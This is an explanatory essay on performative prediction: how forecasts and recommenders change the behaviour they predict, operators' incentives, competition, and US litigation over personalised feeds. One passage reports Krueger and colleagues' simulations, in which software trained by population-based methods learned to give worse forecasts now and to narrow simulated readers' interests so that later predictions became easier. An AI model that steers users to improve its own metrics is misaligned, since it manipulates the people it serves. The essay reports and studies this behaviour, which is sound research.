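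Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a general procedure in which the operator deploys a range of models as an experiment, fits a formula for the distribution map to the results, and picks the model that the formula implies is best. The result can be badly wrong if the formula has the wrong shape. For example, a bank that had only ever made forecasts between 30% and 40% would have to guess what happens near zero. Another approach is to assume only that similar models have similar effects, and keep trying models in the regions that could still contain the best one. This needs fewer assumptions but more experiments, and in lending each experiment means charging borrowers different interest rates and waiting to see who defaults.

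### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting what will happen under each possible action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example about Covid-19. Suppose that policymakers will impose social distancing if a forecaster thinks many cases are more likely than not, and that distancing always works. If the forecaster predicts many cases, there will be few, and if she predicts few, there will be many. She can instead predict many cases without distancing and few with it. The policymakers then impose distancing, there are few cases, and the forecast is correct.

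For the bank, a conditional forecast would list the default rate to expect at each interest rate. It might predict that 20% of the group will default at the lowest interest rate and 40% at the one the bank now charges. Both figures still hold if the bank changes its interest rate. The bank also can't treat 40% as a fact about the applicants alone, because the same forecast contains the lower figure. If it keeps charging the higher rate, it does so knowing that this will cause twice as many defaults as the lowest rate would.

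This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action that the forecaster has listed. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things can influence which others, this is exactly the condition that guarantees a correct forecast. This condition could easily fail in lending. If the bank shares its forecast with other lenders, they may refuse the borrower credit when she needs it to get through a bad month, and she may default even at the lowest interest rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues also write that conditioning on the interest rate could deal with the rate's effect, but that strategic behaviour, such as applicants changing their payment patterns to get a better score, is harder to fix.

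A forecaster may also have a reason to lie. In a version of an example adapted by Boeken and colleagues, one treatment cures half of all patients and another cures a quarter. A doctor uses whichever has the better forecast, and a hospital pays the forecaster more when the squared error for the treatment used is lower. If the forecaster tells the truth, the doctor chooses the better treatment, and the expected error is 0.25. If the forecaster says that the better treatment cures only 20%, the doctor chooses the worse one, whose results are easier to predict, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the doctor never uses the better treatment.

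They prove that the usual ways of scoring forecasts can't in general prevent this, and they suggest two remedies. The hospital could pay the forecaster mainly according to how many patients recover, with a small bonus for accuracy. Or it could estimate how much of the error is due to the treatment being unpredictable, and penalise him only for the rest. He would then gain nothing by lying, and he would lose something if doctors used both treatments at least occasionally.

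The same need for variety arises in training. Boeken and colleagues show that a single round of retraining is enough to produce a correct and stable conditional forecast if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, every action has some chance of being taken, and the model is flexible enough to represent the truth. For the bank, the second condition means lending to some applicants at every interest rate on the list. They acknowledge that the first condition "may be hard to motivate" in practice. Their theory also assumes a list of separate actions, whereas a bank could charge any interest rate within a range.

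### What remains hard

Most of these results assume that people have no memory, so the distribution map gives the same data for a model whenever the bank deploys it, regardless of what the bank did before. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in lending, applicants may take years to learn how a model works and adapt to it. Researchers have extended the theory to such cases by letting the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model, and have proved that retraining still converges if both influences are weak enough.

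An operator that makes the right change can still be misled if the response is slow. Suppose the bank in the lending example is at the stable point and switches to a forecast of zero, but only half of the old forecast's remaining effect wears off in each round. The default rate falls from 40% to 30%, then to 25%, then to 22.5%. With a forecast of zero, the average error equals the default rate, so it is 0.30 in the first round and 0.25 in the second, both worse than the 0.24 the bank had before. The change doesn't look like an improvement until the third round, when the error falls to 0.225, and a bank that reviewed it after the first round would probably have reversed it.

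Several operators may also affect the same people. Suppose that each borrower has loans from two banks, and that each bank's forecast has half the effect that the single bank's had. If both banks forecast 40%, both are at a stable point. If one bank alone lowers its forecast to zero, its error rises from 0.24 to 0.30, because the other bank is still charging the borrowers a high interest rate. If both banks forecast zero, each has an error of 0.20, but neither can reach that result alone, however well it understands its customers. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that researchers have found conditions under which the models of several operators who keep retraining will settle down, but that in some cases the models change chaotically instead.

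The largest gap is in the evidence about how real people respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To collect one, researchers would have to deploy many models on real people, which could be very expensive or unethical, and they would still learn only about the models they had tried. Most experiments therefore combine real records with an invented response. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, for example, took credit records from a public dataset and assumed that applicants would adjust features such as their number of open credit lines according to a fixed formula. Experiments like this can test whether an algorithm works under the assumed response, but not whether borrowers actually respond that way.

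## The view that the operator's aims decide the result

A bank that knew exactly how borrowers respond to its forecasts would still have to decide what it wanted from those borrowers. Some economists, lawyers and computer scientists think this decision matters more than the feedback between forecasts and behavior. They argue that feedback becomes dangerous when an algorithm's operator wants something that its customers, or the people it makes predictions about, do not.

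The lending example, in which a forecast of *t* leads to a default rate of 0.2 + 0.5*t*, is a simple illustration of this view. Suppose the bank sells its loans to investors and then makes a bet that pays out for each default. It no longer has a reason to forecast accurately. It profits most from forecasting *t* = 1, because that forecast brings the highest interest rate, which leads 70% of borrowers to default.

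| What the bank wants | Forecast it chooses | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| A model that fits its latest records | 40% | 40% |
| The lowest error after deployment | 0% | 20% |
| As many defaults as possible | 100% | 70% |

The borrowers, and the way they respond, are the same in every row.

The bank could even present its forecast of 100% as a success, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers it labelled as future defaulters did default. But only 200 would have defaulted at the lowest interest rate, so the bank's own charges produced the other 500 correct predictions. In *Predatory predictions and the ethics of predictive analytics*, Martin (2023) argues that firms can have a market incentive to put too many people in a category that calls for a penalty, which then makes the label look correct. She holds that a firm has a duty to separate the effect of its treatment from the predictive power of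 its model, and to bear more of the cost of penalising people. Her argument does not establish how many firms act on this incentive. The deception also depends on people judging the model by its number of correct predictions. The bank's average squared error would be 0.30, worse than for any other forecast, so anyone who checked that figure would see a problem.

### Performative power

An operator's aims matter only as far as it can act on them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure an operator's ability to change people with this formula:

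*P* = sup<sub>*f* ∈ *F*</sub> (1/|*U*|) Σ<sub>*u* ∈ *U*</sub> E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*))]

- *U* is the set of people who deal with the firm, and |*U*| is how many of them there are.
- *F* is the set of actions open to the firm at a given moment, such as the models it could deploy.
- *z*(*u*) is the data about person *u* as things stand, and *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*.
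- "dist" is a measure of how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance, since people don't respond in exactly the same way every time.
- The sum divided by |*U*| is the average change per person, and "sup" (supremum) picks out the action for which that average is largest.

In the lending example, let *z*(*u*) be a borrower's chance of default. If the bank now forecasts 40%, every borrower's chance is 40%. The bank could lower it to 20% or raise it to 70%, so its performative power is 0.3, the larger of the two changes. The formula doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat power as a potential for harm, and say that showing actual harm requires further arguments.

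An investigator can use the formula without knowing a firm's prices, rivals or objective, but has to choose whom and what to measure. On a video site, *U* could be the viewers and *z* the hours each spends on extreme videos, or *U* could be the people who make videos and *z* the length of their videos. The investigator doesn't have to test every possible action, because the firm's power is at least as large as the effect of any one of them. Hardt and colleagues take their example from an earlier study of real clicks on search advertisements. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised its average clicks per appearance by 0.0048, or 21%, from 0.0233. If the advertisements one person sees don't affect what another person clicks, the search engine's power over these clicks is at least 0.0048. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe a randomised experiment with ordinary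 search results.

Economists call a firm a price taker if it is too small to affect the market price, like one wheat farm among thousands. A price maker, such as the only water company in a town, can choose its price. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw the same distinction for predictions. A firm without performative power has to take people as they are and can improve its results only by learning more about them, while a firm with that power can also steer their behavior.

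By the theorem behind this comparison, a firm that simply fits its model to existing data has an error after deployment at most 4*LP* above the lowest achievable error, where *L* limits how much the error can change when the data change. A firm with little power therefore has little to gain from steering, but the theorem doesn't imply that a powerful firm has much to gain. With *P* = 0.3 in the lending example, the limit is 1.2, which is more than the largest possible error, while the bank gains 0.04 by moving to the optimal forecast.

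### What rivals do to an operator's power

Hardt and colleagues also worked out how performative power depends on competition, using a model of a firm that accepts or rejects people who can change themselves to meet its rule. If a bank's loan is worth $500 to an applicant and a credit union's loan is worth $300 to her, she will spend up to $200 to look better to the bank. If the credit union closed, she would spend up to $500. So a firm has the most power when people have no alternative, but even a monopoly has none if what it offers is no better than going without.

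Personalisation increases the bank's power over applicants. A single pass mark mainly affects applicants just below it, because those above already pass and those far below give up. If the bank can set a different pass mark for each applicant, it can push each one to spend as much as they are willing to. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalisation gives a firm as much power as the model allows.

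In this model, a bank can use its power against applicants even if its only aim is accuracy. Because applicants inflate their scores, the bank minimizes its error by raising its pass mark by exactly the amount they are willing to spend. The applicant who only just qualifies then spends $200 to get a loan worth $200 more to her than the alternative, so she is no better off than if the bank had turned her down.

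Two identical banks are enough to reduce each one's power to zero. If one sets its pass mark above break-even, the other can set a slightly lower one and take all the applicants. They undercut each other until both break even. Neither can then go lower without making a loss, and if either goes higher, applicants go to the other bank without having to change anything. The same logic appears in Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, in which two firms selling identical goods compete until neither makes a profit.

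This result needs strong assumptions. Applicants have to know both banks' rules and always choose the better offer, and the two services have to be perfect substitutes. The result also assumes that each bank judges applicants by a single score, that the chance an applicant will repay the loan rises steadily with that score, and that the banks have already reached an equilibrium with the same pass mark. Hardt and colleagues also count only the actions that don't lose the firm money, so the theorem doesn't cover an owner who would accept losses to promote a political cause, however many competitors there are.

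Real people rarely calculate as these applicants do, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that models of perfectly rational applicants predict sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't occur. Changing other parts of the model can also reverse the conclusion. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Recommendation Power and Competition*, study two rival firms that recommend products whose quality buyers discover only by using them. They find that, under some conditions, both firms give biased recommendations that reduce the total benefit to buyers and sellers, but neither would if the products differed more.

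Competition can make things worse for the people predicted. Suppose again that several banks lend to the same borrowers and share their influence on defaults equally, and that each wants the lowest error after deployment. With two banks, neither can gain by changing its forecast alone when both forecast 30%, and 35% of borrowers then default, compared with 20% under a single bank. With ten banks, just over 39% default. As each bank's influence shrinks, it has less reason to hold its forecast down, and the default rate approaches the stable point of 40%. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that many small firms with the same objective end up near a stable point, while firms that collude can reach the optimum that a monopoly would choose. Whether the monopoly's choice is better for borrowers depends on its aim, since 70% of them would default under a monopoly that wanted defaults.

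### What an operator might want

In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) start from an independent-advice benchmark, which is what an adviser who cared only about the user's interest would recommend. They then list fifteen other objectives that could lead a platform's recommendations to depart from this benchmark.

| Kind of aim | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Financial, with an immediate return | Commission on other firms' sales; sales of the platform's own products; getting users to pay closer to the most they would accept; payment for recommendations; more space for advertisements; learning users' preferences |
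| Financial, with a later return | Keeping users engaged; shaping how they perceive what is on offer; steering demand to suit operations; making users depend on the firm's other services; protecting the platform's position as a gateway |
| Political or cultural | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; the platform's integrity and safety |

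Eleven of the fifteen are financial. Politics and culture are hard to separate in the other four, since a platform that promotes religious films, for example, may have both political and cultural aims. Some departures from independent advice may be welcome. Few people would object if a platform refused to recommend a dangerous slimming pill to someone who asked for it.

Arun (2026), in *Restricting Platform Creep*, thinks that law has paid too little attention to political and cultural aims. She describes "super platforms", firms whose influence extends beyond their own services to the press, universities and policymaking, including policy about the firms themselves. She argues that antitrust law can reduce such a firm's market power but can't deal with political influence that undermines the law. A measure of performative power, which is a firm's ability to affect its participants by changing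 an algorithm, would miss much of this influence unless the investigator chose a very broad set of people and outcomes to study.

An operator with a political aim may be able to use political information that its recommender already contains. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, trained a recommender on the content that nearly 40,000 users of X had shared. The trained model arranged the users from left to right, independently of their age and gender. The researchers then altered this part of the model and examined the trade-offs between the political leaning, diversity and relevance of its recommendations. The experiment shows that an operator could make such changes, but it isn't evidence that X does so, because the researchers generated the recommendations themselves.

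An outsider can't tell from the list of objectives which of them a platform is pursuing. In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) point out that users and sellers often can't observe whether a product is at the top because it is relevant, because somebody paid, or because the platform gains from its sale. They add that the same practice can serve different purposes.

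### Where an aim enters a system

Operators can first build in an aim when they choose the target to predict. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the difficulty of measuring what we truly care about as a recurring fault of predictive decision systems. Because of this difficulty, the operator has to choose a substitute, such as watch time. YouTube adopted watch time as a sign that viewers were getting value from a video, whereas Hardt and colleagues use it in their example as a stand-in for how much money a channel brings the platform. It could be a fair measure of both for some videos and of only one for others.

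The training labels can also reflect the operator's aims. If YouTube's engineers had written a different reward formula for clicks, they would have trained their model to recommend different videos.

An operator that has accurate predictions still has to turn them into a ranking. Franck and Peitz show how much can depend on a single number. Let *v* be a platform's estimate of what a product is worth to a user, and *p* its price. The platform gives each product the score

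*s* = *v* − α*p*

and recommends the one with the highest score. If α is 1, the score is the user's gain from buying the product. If α is 0, the platform ignores the price.

Suppose one pair of headphones is worth $100 to a user and costs $80, and another is worth $90 and costs $50. With α = 1, the scores are 20 and 40, and the platform recommends the cheaper pair. With α = 0, the scores are 100 and 90, and it recommends the more expensive pair, which leaves her $20 worse off. The platform's estimates of what she likes are equally accurate in both cases, so testing them would not reveal which α it uses.

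Franck and Peitz also connect α to whose interests the platform serves. If the platform gives the user's gain a weight of λ and the seller's profit a weight of 1 − λ, and all the products cost the same to make, then α = 2 − 1/λ. So α is 1 if the platform counts only the user's gain (λ = 1), and 0 if it weights the two equally (λ = ½). With the two pairs of headphones, the recommendation switches to the more expensive pair once λ falls below 0.6.

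A platform's source of income affects which α suits it. *Recommendation Design, Pricing, and Regulation* (Marstaller, 2026) models a platform that takes a percentage of each sale. A ranking that responds strongly to price makes sellers compete harder, and the platform can then take more of what buyers and sellers gain. If a regulator caps the percentage, the platform may respond by giving price less weight, and buyers then lose part of the cap's benefit. A cap on a fixed fee per sale can work better, because the platform then has a stronger interest in the number of sales than in their value.

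The best-known warning that a search engine's income can bias its rankings came from Google's founders, while Google was still a Stanford research project. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) reported that one of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

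Brin and Page gave two examples. A search engine called OpenText reportedly sold companies the top places in its results, which caused an uproar, and it did not survive. Another major search engine failed to return a large airline's home page in searches for the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. Brin and Page were more worried about bias that nobody would notice. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower those of competitors, and the market would probably tolerate it. They concluded that the world needed a transparent search engine run by academics. Their examples don't establish how common such bias was, but they make clear how a search engine's income could bias its results, and Google later depended on advertising.

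A platform without advertisements can still have a reason to bias its recommendations. Drugov and Jeon (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, model a platform like Netflix, which is funded by subscriptions and offers both its own programmes and other companies'. It pays those companies a fixed fee, so it gains nothing immediately by sending viewers to one programme instead of another. But steering viewers towards its own programmes now can strengthen its position when it next bargains with those companies.

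After ranking products, a platform can still change what people choose through the display, without altering any score. For example, it can give one product a badge, make it the default, or put it in a larger box.

In many organisations, staff act on the predictions, and the rules they follow can matter as much as the model. One school could give its list of likely dropouts to a tutor who would try to keep them, while another could give its list to a head teacher who wanted weak pupils to leave before the exams. The same scores would then reduce dropouts in the first school and increase them in the second.

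### Steering that nobody intends

Operators can also steer people by accident. Suppose a video site judges its software by how long people watch over a year, and viewers with narrow tastes are easier to keep watching. Software that narrows people's tastes will then get better results than software that only finds what they already like. If the site tries many versions and keeps the most successful one, it may narrow tastes without anyone planning to.

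Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when this happens. They began from the idea that software may perform better by changing people, even if its training never rewards it for doing so. If engineers adjust a model only to reduce its error on the current case, the training doesn't reward it for making later cases easier. The researchers asked whether changing the training method could alter that, even if the measure of success stayed the same.

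Their simplest test involves no people. In each round, the software forecasts two random numbers that average zero, so its best forecast for both is zero. But whenever it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and so easy to predict. With ordinary training, the software almost never learned to make the next round easier by giving a bad forecast in the current one.

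The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of the software learn side by side. At regular intervals, the computer replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies their settings. When the population was large, the software often did learn to give the bad forecast. Copies that happened to make later rounds easier had lower errors when the computer compared them, so it kept them.

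In another test, the software could give up half a point in one round to gain a whole point in the next, although the engineers had set it to value only the current round. Population-based training again led it to make the sacrifice. Q-learning, a common training method that did not involve a population, did the same in three out of five runs. The software usually repeated its previous move, so the reward for the last round's sacrifice tended to arrive just as it was making another, and it learned to associate sacrificing with the reward.

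Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Each reader belonged to a type with its own interests. When the recommender put an article at the top of a reader's page, readers of that type became more interested in its topic. They also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the topic interested them. The recommender was a very small neural network that tried to predict which article a reader would click. The researchers ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 in which the computer compared a population of 20 recommenders every ten steps by accuracy alone.

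The recommenders in the population became accurate sooner. Readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at the same accuracy, so a recommender seems to need to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing its readers.

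The experiment was a simulation, and the researchers wrote the rules by which readers' interests grew and uninterested readers left, so it is no evidence that real readers behave that way. It does show that if readers change in response to recommendations, selecting the most accurate recommender can speed up the change, even though nobody has asked for it.

Companies make a similar selection when they test several versions of a program on real users in randomised trials and keep the one with the best results. Hardt and colleagues classify this as a way of optimising a model for its effects on people as well as its fit to past data. If a video site keeps whichever version leads to the most viewing after a month, it rewards both matching videos to users' tastes and changing those tastes. The simulation can't show how much each contributes on a real platform.

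Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, which was to move each copy of the software to a different simulated environment at every step, so that a copy that made later predictions easier would help a competitor instead of itself. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations, where the software still made the sacrifice up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work on the simulated news site.

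## The view that the danger is overstated

The simulated readers in Krueger and colleagues' study changed their interests because the researchers had written the rules that way. Sceptics think real people are much harder to influence, and that critics often mistake an ordinary service for manipulation. *In Defense of Algorithms*, an essay in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, presents much of their case, drawing on research up to 2022. It is mainly about social media, but several of its arguments apply just as well to shops and search engines.

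### Nobody wants an unsorted list

When Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, it showed friends' posts in order of time. Many users were soon getting more posts than they could read, and in 2013 the company largely replaced the time-ordered feed with one ranked by an algorithm. The problem is far worse on YouTube. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, a ruling on feeds for minors, the federal judge Edward Davila (2026) notes that the site hosts 20 billion videos. A viewer who read one title a second would need more than 600 years to read them all, so somebody has to choose the ten that fit on the screen. Even putting posts in order of time is a choice, since it favours people who post often.

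Sceptics conclude that a platform can treat items unequally without harming anyone. Although Franck and Peitz worry about platforms' power over recommendations, they agree that an unsorted list is the wrong benchmark, because selecting and ordering items is part of the service. They also warn that a difference in ranking doesn't by itself show that anyone was harmed.

Whether a ranking harms buyers can depend on how sellers react. Suppose a shopping site moves sellers who deliver within a day to the top of its results. If nothing else changes, some buyers will pay extra for speed they don't need, and the rule looks harmful. But if slower sellers speed up and cut their prices to compete for the top places, buyers may gain overall. Franck and Peitz point out that a ranking's estimated effect on welfare can switch between positive and negative, depending on whether the estimate accounts for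 such reactions.

So it isn't enough to complain that a ranking isn't neutral, but critics can compare it with independent advice. Both headphone rankings described earlier are selections, but one leaves the buyer $20 worse off than the other.

### Customers can leave

Customers can leave an operator that serves them badly. YouTube accepted a fall in views when it stopped rewarding misleading titles, which makes sense for a company that wants people to come back. It changed its recommendations again in early 2019, and an essay in Reason argues that if the old ones did lead viewers towards extremism, the company corrected the fault without any new law. In theory, competition between two identical operators can remove their power to steer customers altogether.

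The 2019 change is weak evidence for this argument, because the essay doesn't show that viewers had been leaving. Public criticism may have been a bigger reason for the change.

A user who leaves might also have to give up ten years of photos and a group of friends who post nowhere else. If she values these at $50, the platform can be up to $50 worse for her than its best rival before she leaves. Her friends could solve part of the problem by moving with her, but somebody has to go first. Franck and Peitz describe how a platform can use its recommendations to make leaving even harder, for example by penalising sellers who offer better terms elsewhere or by keeping a rival too small to be useful.

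Customers also have to notice that something is wrong. The buyer who got the more expensive headphones is probably pleased with them, because she still gained from the purchase and never saw the cheaper pair that would have been a better deal. Reviewers can catch this kind of steering where everyone sees the same prices, but it is much harder to catch in a feed that only one person sees.

Customers' freedom to stop using a product protects people who aren't customers even less. A landlord who is happy with his tenant-screening software has no reason to drop it, even if it treats tenants badly.

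### People click what they already wanted

Reason accuses critics of relying on the "hypodermic needle" theory, the idea that the media can inject opinions into a passive audience. It argues that people who have seen the sun won't believe a post that says it is blue, and that a feed mostly reveals tastes people already had.

The essay's best evidence is a 2022 study by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, who examined the YouTube activity of 1,181 people. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment. They typically subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to people who didn't subscribe, and those people seldom clicked on the recommendations.

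This is hard to reconcile with the idea that YouTube was turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists. But it doesn't rule out an earlier influence. Some of the subscribers may have first found the channels through recommendations, and as Reason concedes, researchers can't go back and study the system YouTube used before 2019.

Clicks don't quite record taste either. The essay includes a complaint that Netflix kept recommending Korean dramas after a mother-in-law borrowed the account for a month.

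Prior preference can't explain everything, because the search advertising study described earlier showed that a higher position alone can win an item extra clicks. But it is probably much easier to change which advertisement people click than which political party they support, and experiments that altered people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Critics and sceptics can therefore both be right, since an algorithm can change what people click, and make a great deal of money for an operator paid by the click, without changing their minds about anything important.

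### Human advisers have interests too

The people algorithms replace had interests of their own. Suppose an estate agent earns 3% of a house's sale price, and two more weeks of work would raise the price by $10,000. The seller would gain $9,700 and the agent only $300, so the agent may well advise taking the first offer.

Human advisers have also used predictive data to steer people. Davila discusses a 2011 Supreme Court case about drug companies' sales representatives, who used pharmacy records of each doctor's prescriptions to make their pitches to doctors more effective. Vermont tried to restrict the practice, and the Court struck down its law.

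Researchers can give an algorithm the same case a thousand times and change one detail, which they can't do with an estate agent or a secretary. Reason describes a test of this sort by computer scientists at North Carolina State University, who opened new accounts with three email services and signed up for messages from political candidates. Gmail marked more messages from right-wing candidates as spam, while Outlook and Yahoo marked more from left-wing ones. After the researchers started reading messages and correcting the filters, the bias in Gmail almost disappeared, but the bias in the other two did not.

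The comparison with human advisers is fair, and critics who show only that an algorithm is biased have not made it. But outsiders can test an algorithm only if they have access to it, and platforms keep their formulas secret and change them constantly. A test also has to cover the ranking itself, not only the predictions used to produce it.

Scale also matters, because a single change to a large platform's ranking affects all its users on the same day, whereas estate agents have different habits and a seller who distrusts one can ask another. A lawyer who secretly took money from the other side could also be struck off, and few operators of recommendation software face a comparable penalty.

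### Arranging posts as a form of speech

Technology companies argue differently in American courts, claiming a right to arrange other people's posts as they see fit, whatever influence this gives them. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars governments from abridging free speech, and courts have long held that it also protects those who select from what others have written or said. A newspaper can refuse to print a politician's reply to its criticism, and the organisers of a parade can exclude a group whose message they dislike.

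In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had looked mainly at the best-known feeds and not at everything else the laws might cover. It did not decide whether either law was valid.

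A bare majority of five justices nevertheless said that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they use their written standards to decide which posts to display in those feeds and in what order. Under the First Amendment, the majority said, a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of opinions. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court didn't need to address the matter.

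In a footnote, the US Supreme Court declined to address "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority, wrote separately that the law might treat such feeds differently. She also asked whether any human has made a choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to identify them. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, argues that the Court signalled protection only for curation that enforces a platform's own content rules. McBrien is a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy.

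None of this is evidence that feeds are harmless. If the majority is right, a platform's owner may use its rules to favour one side in politics, and the state can't object that this has unbalanced the debate.

### California's limits on feeds for minors

A 2024 California law, SB 976, raises the question that the footnote left open. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not give minors a feed that selects other users' posts based on information about the minors or their devices. Minors can still search for videos and ask for the work of particular creators. NetChoice challenged the law, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, largely left it in force in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson (2025). The court thought each company would have to bring its own case, because some feeds express a platform's message while others mostly reflect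 what users want.

Google, Meta and TikTok did so. MediaPost's *Platforms Press To Halt California Ban On Recommendations* quotes Google's claim that YouTube's recommendations "reflect its own editorial judgments" about what each user will find valuable. On 5 August 2026 Davila refused to block the law. He separated two stages in the making of a feed:

1. The company removes or demotes posts that break its written rules. This is expression, because people at the company have decided that hate speech, for example, is bad. SB 976 doesn't restrict it.
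2. Software predicts how likely the user is to like each remaining post, comment on it or watch it to the end, and combines the predictions into a score. Nobody at the company has decided that cats are good, even if the user's feed is full of them.

Davila called the result "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies pointed out that their staff had chosen the software's objective, such as engagement. Davila replied that choosing such an objective doesn't express a message.

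Davila's mirror is a doubtful description of how feeds work. When YouTube adopted watch time as its objective, its viewers' interests didn't change overnight, but their recommendations did. A feed reflects its operator's objective as well as its users' tastes. Davila could still be right about the law if an objective isn't a message.

Together, his reasoning and *Moody* oddly give strong constitutional protection to an owner who demotes posts because of their politics, but possibly none to one who only wants people to keep watching. That will do little to reassure people whose main fear is political steering.

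The companies appealed. Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, complained that Davila had relied on awkward language in a footnote about a matter the Court wasn't considering. In September a group of law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, supported the companies. According to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026), they argued that constitutional protection covers how a speaker presents material as well as its content, including decisions about which messages belong together. On this view, an editor who fills a page with whatever readers like best is still making editorial decisions.

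Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, adds that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful videos they seem to enjoy. Davila answered that they can search. Searching works for a teenager who knows what to look for, but it is a poor substitute for recommendations when there are 20 billion videos.

California argues in response to the appeal that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). When it passed SB 976, the state legislature cited a finding that more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media "constantly", and a US Surgeon General's report that raised concerns about sleep, depression and self-harm. An article in Reason, written before the law existed, described the evidence for addiction as thin and cited a study in which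 95.6% of adolescents did not count as excessive internet users. Neither figure isolates the effect of a personalised feed. Davila didn't have to decide whether feeds harm children, because the companies had failed to show that the feeds were speech. He noted that further evidence could change the result.

California claims both that a feed only reflects what children already want and that it forms new habits in them. These claims are in some tension, because the first makes it less obvious how the second could happen. Both can be true, since a bar that serves a drinker exactly what he orders can still make his drinking worse, but the state needs to show that feeds do something similar.

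In September 2026 California went further with a second law, AB 1709, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16 even if a parent consents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $50,000 per affected minor. Meta, Google and TikTok have all sued to block it (Patton, 2026, *Meta, Google and TikTok Sue to Block California Law Protecting Minors*).

Google filed its suit on 4 November. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Google sues to block California's under-16 feed ban on YouTube*, the company now leads with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users publish. Google argues that choosing the next video is a publisher's work, so the federal law overrides California's. It also makes the First Amendment argument, but only about personalised feeds, not autoplay.

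The two arguments can conflict. Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for its own speech, and AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* warns that some judges see *Moody* as a reason to deny personalised recommendations that protection. A company that persuades a court that its feed is its own speech may then face lawsuits over what the feed does.

### The questions of fact

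The claim that arranging posts is speech could succeed even if feeds were extremely influential. The sceptics' other arguments depend on the answers to four questions:

- How strong is the feedback? If recommendations barely affect what people want later, a record of clicks is mostly a record of prior taste.
- How far can an operator move people, and in what? A large effect on which advertisement they click is compatible with almost none on how they vote.
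- Do operators use this influence against their customers or the people they make predictions about, or does the fear of losing business stop them?
- Can outsiders tell? Customers can't leave because of steering they never notice, and an algorithm that could be tested is no safer than a human adviser if nobody is able to test it.

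## Does feedback hide errors? Evidence from policing, medicine and schools

A forecast that makes itself come true can pass an ordinary test of accuracy even if it was wrong to begin with. To detect such an error, researchers need evidence that the forecast couldn't affect. They have found some in policing and schools, though less than people's strong opinions on the subject might suggest.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

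Many American police forces have used software to decide where to patrol. One of the best-known programs, PredPol, divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and forecasts the crime in each. Its designers borrowed the formula from the study of earthquake aftershocks:

λ<sub>*n*</sub>(*t*) = μ<sub>*n*</sub> + Σ θω e<sup>−ω(*t* − *t<sub>i</sub>*)</sup>

Here λ<sub>*n*</sub>(*t*) is the program's forecast of the crime rate in box *n* at time *t*, and μ<sub>*n*</sub> is the box's long-term rate. The sum covers the crimes that police have recorded there, at times *t<sub>i</sub>*. Each crime raises the forecast by θω when it happens, and the increase then fades, faster if ω is large. Officers patrol the boxes with the highest forecasts. The formula does not use race, but it leaves out crimes that never reached the police records.

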